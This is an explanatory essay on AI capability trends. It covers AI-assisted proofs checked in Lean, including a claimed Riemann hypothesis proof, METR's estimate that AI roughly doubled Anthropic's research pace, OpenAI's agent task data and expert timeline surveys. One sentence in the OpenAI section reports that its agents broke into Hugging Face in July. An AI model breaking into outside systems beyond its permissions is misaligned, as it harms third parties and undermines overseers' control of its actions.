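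METR's November update included two tasks chosen to test judgement. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary, the researchers considered none useful. Accounts of the update differ on how close the best designs came, but none describes the models as matching METR's staff. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

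Two kinds of task are a small sample. Philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so a model's score may depend on whose opinion counts as correct. A single measurement also can't show a trend. Models were very bad at hour-long programming tasks in 2023, but within two years they no longer were.

Designing evaluations is ordinary work at an AI company. Models have read thousands of papers that describe evaluations and can write all the necessary code, but they seem to lack a sense of which measurements would be useful to a researcher. This sense is close to research taste, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would need a great deal of it. The AI Futures Project thinks such a system is likely in 2027. The trend on METR's programming tasks makes that date look reasonable, but nobody has yet measured how fast models' judgement is improving.

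## AI results on unsolved mathematical problems

Success on unsolved mathematical problems is strong evidence that a model can work out something new. Unlike almost every benchmark question, an unsolved problem has no known answer that the model might have seen in training. A proof is also easier to judge conclusively than a business plan, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't.

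An AI result counts as solving an open problem only if nobody had already solved it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. This mistake is much less likely with a famous problem, because many specialists would know if someone had solved it. Even then, a model may have read most of the ideas it needs.

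### What a proof checker guarantees

People can't always settle whether a long proof is right. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal spent years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but couldn't certify the whole argument. Hales therefore looked for a way to have a computer check it.

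Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first states in code that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then some whole number *k* satisfies *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The proof supplies *k* = *m* + *n* and the rule of algebra that makes the two sides equal. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step obeys the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed first.

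The kernel itself could have a bug. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

A proof checker's kernel cannot verify that a formal statement expresses the claim mathematicians care about. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a conjecture that involves subtraction can become false, or trivially true, if whoever formalizes it forgets this. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about any proof an AI writes in Lean: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Software can help with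 the last three, but somebody who understands the mathematics has to answer the first.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, AI systems first reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Lean's own timeline also lists a gold for Aristotle, Harmonic's system, which used Lean. The problems were new, but their setters knew the solutions, and the best teenagers can solve them in a few hours.

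Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder, with problems at the level of mathematical research, although the people who wrote them know the answers. When Epoch launched the benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems. Tests like this may have missed some of the improvement. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, METR observed that mathematics scores hadn't started rising much faster even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

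In February 2026, open problems still seemed out of AI's reach to some leading mathematicians. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported that Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, had never seen a plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea". He and several colleagues had just set models a test based on their own unpublished research.

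Three months later, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Understanding AI newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

OpenAI's next major claim, announced on 8 September, was an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's answer was that it could, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Proving this version would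 count as a solution under the official problem description.

Human mathematicians were already close. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results that he obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that they built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI published a written Navier–Stokes proof with Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

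Buzzard's first question applies to OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. On 26 October, the company said that its model had proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, and presented this as part of another Millennium problem. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit wrote in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description excludes existence proofs of this kind unless they also establish further properties. If he is right, the proof could pass every check in Lean and still not meet the requirements of the prize problem.

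OpenAI had also released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, all from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Quanta Magazine counts 377, according to Torres, and says most came from a single prompt. The news aggregator Head Topics, in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that some of the papers have been retracted because of mistakes but doesn't say how many. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the stricter Lean tests on many of the results.

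The number of problems a model has solved doesn't measure its reliability without the number it tried. A model that solved 1% of 70,000 problems would produce 700 results. Commenting on an earlier batch in August, Marcus complained in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that OpenAI hadn't said which problems it had tried and failed to solve. He suspected that OpenAI's real advance might have been finding problems that suited a search for checkable answers. This doubt applies much less to a problem that people had singled out in advance as a test.

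### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 455,052,511 prime numbers below 10 billion, and the standard formula for estimating this number is off by about 3,100. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the zeta function, which takes in a complex number and returns another. His hypothesis is that every input for which the function returns zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly one half. If this is true, the formula's error stays within a known limit, which at 10 billion is about 92,000.

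Checking examples can't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by 2021 that trillions of the zeta function's zeros are in the right place, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. The standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number has been too high wherever anyone has counted them, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

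On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released what he believed was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found while working with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, as Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

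Readers can tell what the code proves without reading all 17 million lines. The claim takes only a few lines, plus the definitions it uses, and Alpöge didn't write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

The other checks were also unusually thorough. Dozens of people compiled the library without errors, according to *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, a report by the Slovak agency TASR. Several independent programs accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT showed some additional checks still running on 22 November, but the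 completed ones had found no errors. The report adds that the library covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family known as Dirichlet functions, but not for every wider class.

Common Dreams was out of date when it called the claim unverified in an article about a post from 22 November, and Williams was right to call the proof independently verified. Before awarding the prize, the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president says its rules date from before AI and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can receive it.

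On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted an attempt by Alessandro Masullo, a 940-page draft written without AI that another mathematician had been reading for months. Within about eight hours, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### What Claude did and what people did

Alpöge chose the problem. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that solving it was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

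He also chose the general approach, which descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To limit how many points could satisfy certain equations, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of these points. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so the method didn't carry over to Riemann's problem.

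Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. They then looked at chains of "theta lifts", transformations used in advanced number theory, in which each lift represented one repetition of a zero. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge considers this suggestion startling and says there were tens of others like it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's statement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, including the remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

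Claude also seems to have carried out most of the later argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Alpöge and Claude wrote the Lean version together. People and conventional software checked it.

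This division of labour is much less certain than the theorem. It rests on the account of Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, which went public that same week. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show who thought of it. Still, Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand parts of the argument, which is good evidence that he didn't supply them. It is harder to tell whether Claude could have managed without an expert to choose the approach. OpenAI's October results suggest that a model can solve lesser problems with very little guidance.

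### Whether finding a proof is abduction

Larson holds that abduction can't come from deduction and induction, and that nobody knows how to program it. A finished proof is pure deduction, so a machine that checks proofs doesn't contradict his view. Finding a proof is different, because the rules of logic don't determine which step to try.

Peirce classed mathematics as deduction, but he recognised that many proofs need something that isn't in the question. To prove that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, for instance, it helps to draw a line through the top corner parallel to the base. The three angles at that corner then make a straight line, and the two outer ones equal the angles at the base. Somebody has to think of adding the line, and their reason for trying it is close to Peirce's pattern for abduction: if this line were there, the result would be a matter of course.

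Claude's suggestion of √*X* looks like a step of this kind. Nobody had given it a list of possible lengths, and the suggestion would be worth trying only if it made the rest of the argument work. Claude couldn't have found it by searching through every possible step. Even ten options at each of 50 steps give 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, so Claude must have had some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones.

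A defender of Larson could accept this and say that Claude recombined ideas from its training data. That seems to fairly describe an earlier result. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in its proof. He told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. But at first glance, he thought Claude's proof was "completely different".

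It is too early to know how original the new proof is. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ranked it as the least understood of three AI-assisted proofs from 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that it appears to draw on the full power of several modern theories. Combining existing theories in a new way can still require abduction, since Copernicus also worked mostly with old data. But Marcus's distinction between solving a problem and building a theory still matters. The proof would be stronger evidence against Larson if it turned out to contain concepts that mathematicians want to use elsewhere.

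### Reasoning without a checker

Larson's defenders have a stronger answer, which is that ideas in mathematics can be checked in a way that everyday reasoning can't. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's ideas for a missing step is right. If a computer can test them all, 5,000 attempts give the model a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. Someone who asks the same model why a friend has stopped calling can't test 5,000 explanations, so the model's advice would be useless if its first guess were right just as rarely.

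Checking an answer also requires a precise question. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines and leave the rest to software, but nobody could formally state what it would mean to understand a joke about sunscreen in a blizzard. People using Lean must still decide only whether the formal statement means what they intended, but on this view that kind of judgment is a large part of everyday reasoning.

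This is a good reason not to infer general reasoning from mathematical success. Understanding AI makes a similar point with the example of hypothetical models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. But the argument abandons much of Larson's original claim. A checker rejects bad ideas but doesn't supply good ones, so the model still has to produce the right hypothesis. Lean also can't check a strategy until somebody has worked out the details, so Claude and Alpöge had to judge which approaches were worth pursuing long before they had a proof to check.

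The lack of a checker does not protect every kind of work from AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Writing code fits that description much better than research taste does.

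## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies do much of their research in code that a computer can test, so AI should be able to speed up this work sooner than most other kinds. In November 2026, after studying Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In measurements OpenAI published the same month, its agents completed far more research tasks than they had in the spring but still failed at most of the longer ones.

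### METR at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

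Access to internal scores mattered because Anthropic had not released its newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Without their scores, a reader could conclude that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who expected an acceleration, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this was a valid reading of the public models, but he thinks the internal ones rule it out.

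METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the improvement were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but some disagreement remained.

METR had not expected to find such a large acceleration. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so METR thought that a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's finding is therefore unlikely to simply reflect its expectations.

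### From 1.1 to 2.9

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its document on the model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included newer unreleased models.

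The confidence interval doesn't account for every choice METR made in analysing the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the 1.9 estimate misleading. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving.

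The estimated speedup depends heavily on the earlier rate of growth. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic's index now rises by 19 points a year and used to rise by 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If it used to rise by 13.6, the same current rate is only 1.4 times as fast. METR lists reasons its estimate might be too high, including that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check.

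METR also says the estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changed people's work. The range of 1.3 to 3 therefore summarizes the assessment better than the "twice as fast" reported in headlines.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so any such estimate relies on ruling out other causes.

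Training compute is the easiest cause to test. Companies have increased it every year, so it can explain faster progress only if it began to grow faster. Some observers suspected that it had. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed to leaked information that Mythos Preview was in a new, larger class of models, and suggested that the jump might be temporary. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

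Similarly, hiring would explain the change only if the company had begun to add useful researchers faster than before. METR had data on headcount and on which staff had contributed to progress, so it could also examine whether a few people mattered most.

The effect of new ideas is harder to separate from the effect of AI. If a researcher thinks of a better training method and AI agents run the fifty experiments that make it work, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. An advance by people could therefore have started the acceleration, and AI could have sustained it later.

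Tadepalli's objection, that computing power for experiments may also have started to grow faster, still stands. METR saw no sign that a shortage of this computing power would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but a company with plenty of it may be progressing faster because it bought so much.

According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. The two explanations partly overlap because companies pay for the computers that run AI agents. An economist may count that money as spending, while METR counts the agents' results as AI's contribution.

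### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on evidence readers couldn't see.

Outsiders can therefore discuss the 1.9 figure and the ways of calculating it, but they can't repeat the reasoning that led to the 80% figure. They also can't judge whether progress is about to hit a limit. METR found no strong evidence of one, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details, and it isn't confident in its final view.

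Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. It is safer to treat the contents of the removed pages as unknown than as support for either side.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the removed details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its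 own analysis in the coming weeks.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators.

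METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

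Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reason to exaggerate its progress to attract investors, but also to understate it to avoid attracting regulators. The August report is evidence against exaggeration, since Anthropic's public account was more modest than its private one.

### Staff estimates and lines of code

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

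People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR experiment from spring 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is more worrying, because better models don't make it easier to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

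METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and concluded that the answers were little help in judging the overall risk.

Anthropic's measurements of code don't depend on memory. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. For example, an agent may write 300 lines for a task that a careful engineer would do in 80.

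Tom's Hardware lists more of Anthropic's figures, all self-reported and unaudited. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is an impressive result on a task that a computer can score by timing the code. It doesn't mean Anthropic can now train models 52 times as fast, because engineers will already have removed much of the waste from the code they use for real training.

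Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold increase in code to estimate the effect on research as a whole. He finds that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard model he tried implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

In a simple version of the argument, research output is a weighted product in which coding has a weight of one third and everything else two thirds. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If each line is worth only half as much as before, useful code has grown fourfold and output has grown by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The conclusion depends on the quality of the code, which nobody has measured. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

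### Why doubling productivity does not double the pace

Forecasters need a definition of "twice as productive" before they can use it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

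Even a real gain of this kind would speed up progress less than it speeds up researchers' work. Suppose a researcher tests one idea at a time, and each test takes three days of her work followed by four days of computing. Suppose also that better algorithms used to provide half of all progress and larger training runs the other half, and that training runs keep growing as before.

| Researcher's productivity | Days to test an idea | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
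|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 5.5 | 1.27 times | 1.14 times |
| 12 times | 4.25 | 1.65 times | 1.32 times |
| Unlimited | 4 | 1.75 times | 1.38 times |

Doubling her productivity saves a day and a half out of seven, which makes algorithmic progress 27% faster and overall progress 14% faster. Even if her work took no time, overall progress would be only 38% faster, because the computing would still take four days.

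A researcher can get around this limit by running several tests at once, if the company has enough computing power, or by choosing better tests so that she needs fewer. A doubling of Anthropic's overall pace would therefore suggest that researchers are doing more than finishing the same experiments sooner. But if extra computing power makes the additional tests possible, part of the speedup that METR credits to AI should be credited to that computing power.

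The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI said the rise coincided with both wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and more available computing power. The data therefore don't show how much each contributed.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on AI in its own research, in September and November 2026. The November one estimates how often agents completed tasks without human help:

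| Human time for the task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied greatly by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for inference (running a finished model for users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds, from the same report (2026), that agents successfully answered 72% of technical questions but succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models.

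OpenAI warns that part of the improvement could come from researchers changing which tasks they give their agents. For example, an agent that succeeds more often at monitoring than at inference code might average a 36% success rate when 20% of its tasks are monitoring and 80% are inference code. If the share of monitoring rose to 40%, the average would rise to 47% without the agent improving at either. Changes in task choice can also lead to underestimates of improvement, because people who trust their agents more tend to give them harder work.

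OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than they did. OpenAI found that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. That was 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, enough to pay for another well-paid engineer. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. These figures measure the resources used in research, so they don't establish that its output has increased.

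OpenAI ran a more informative survey, which asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team does equally well with 60% of its people, those people are 1.67 times as productive. Under Cotra's square-root formula, that raises research output by a factor of 1.29, close to the 1.3 that Tadepalli calculated. This is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's employees reported, probably in part because people exaggerate a gain more easily when they don't have to say what they would give up for it.

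OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index gives the most direct comparison with Anthropic. iXBT reports that it shows leading models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison between these rates is rough because they come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods.

OpenAI may have accelerated less because it was already near the front and had less catching up to do, and because it paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Still, if AI help alone could double a company's pace, one would expect a clearer sign of it at OpenAI, whose researchers use agents so heavily. OpenAI's figures fit METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 better than its estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic alone.

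### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that company data show AI to be far less capable than benchmarks suggest. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes, while agents at Google do so on tasks that take about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert index scores into METR time horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six hours for Google's, or 33 and 41 times as long.

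Specialists can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, which explains some of this gap. But even a tenfold difference would leave OpenAI's tasks at a third of the length the benchmark predicts, and Google's at a quarter. Naam attributes the rest to messy work that a computer can't simply mark right or wrong.

He also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The November success rates allow a rough check. If the two groups of tasks count as three and six hours long, METR's success curve gives these horizons:

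| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure and had grown by only about 30% in seven months. Over the same period, the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling about every five months. That is still fast, though slower than the 3.6 months on METR's latest tasks. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it was fitted to.

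Naam is therefore right that a benchmark time horizon of a working week does not mean an AI can work unsupervised for a week at an AI company. His evidence against rapid AI improvement is weaker. Researchers who can check an agent's work and try again gain a lot from a system that succeeds half the time, but those who want to leave it unattended overnight have gained much less since March.

### Who has the ideas

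Forecasts of an AI that can replace researchers depend on its ability to choose what to work on. OpenAI asked its staff who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

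This had begun to change by the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. Researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Those working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

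These recollections suggest that AI had begun to contribute ideas in a field where researchers can test them, but they come from one company, and people may not notice where an idea came from. The same staff complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and OpenAI's accounts are consistent with this. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, The Indian Express reports.

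### What carries over to other fields

This evidence strongly suggests that AI is having a real effect on the pace of progress in AI research, but a doubling across the industry looks unlikely so far. Anthropic may have doubled its pace, but the public evidence for that depends heavily on one index, and only METR and Anthropic have seen the rest of the evidence.

The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer ones. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast at programming without improving twice as fast at negotiating a contract.

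AI companies are also unusually well suited to using AI. Their work is already on computers, their staff know how to direct agents, and their agents can run many experiments without waiting for a customer or a patient. A hospital can't test fifty ways of organising its wards overnight. Even within OpenAI, success rates ranged from 25% to 79%, so an average for AI research is a poor guide to what agents would do in a hospital.

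Figures like OpenAI's from law firms, hospitals and engineering companies would be much better evidence. They would need to cover the same mix of tasks each month, so that easier assignments couldn't explain a rising success rate, and to include the time people spent checking and correcting the results.

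## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Few people can examine an AI company's unreleased models, so most have to decide whose judgement to trust. Surveys show what large groups of researchers expect, and past predictions give some idea of whose expectations have been right. Most surveyed researchers expect human-level AI much later than the AI Futures Project does, but groups of experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

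### Dates for human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies.

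It asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042. In 2016 it had been 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. A separate question, about when machines could do every occupation, produced much later dates:

| Answers from | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
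|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be almost the same. AI Impacts isn't sure why they differ so much. Perhaps "task" makes respondents think of reading an X-ray, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a nurse does in a day. Quoting 2042 alone gives a misleading picture of what these researchers believe.

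Quoting a single year also leaves out how uncertain the researchers are. In the 2023 round of the survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later date for AGI, based on newer answers. The institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system on sale to the public that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

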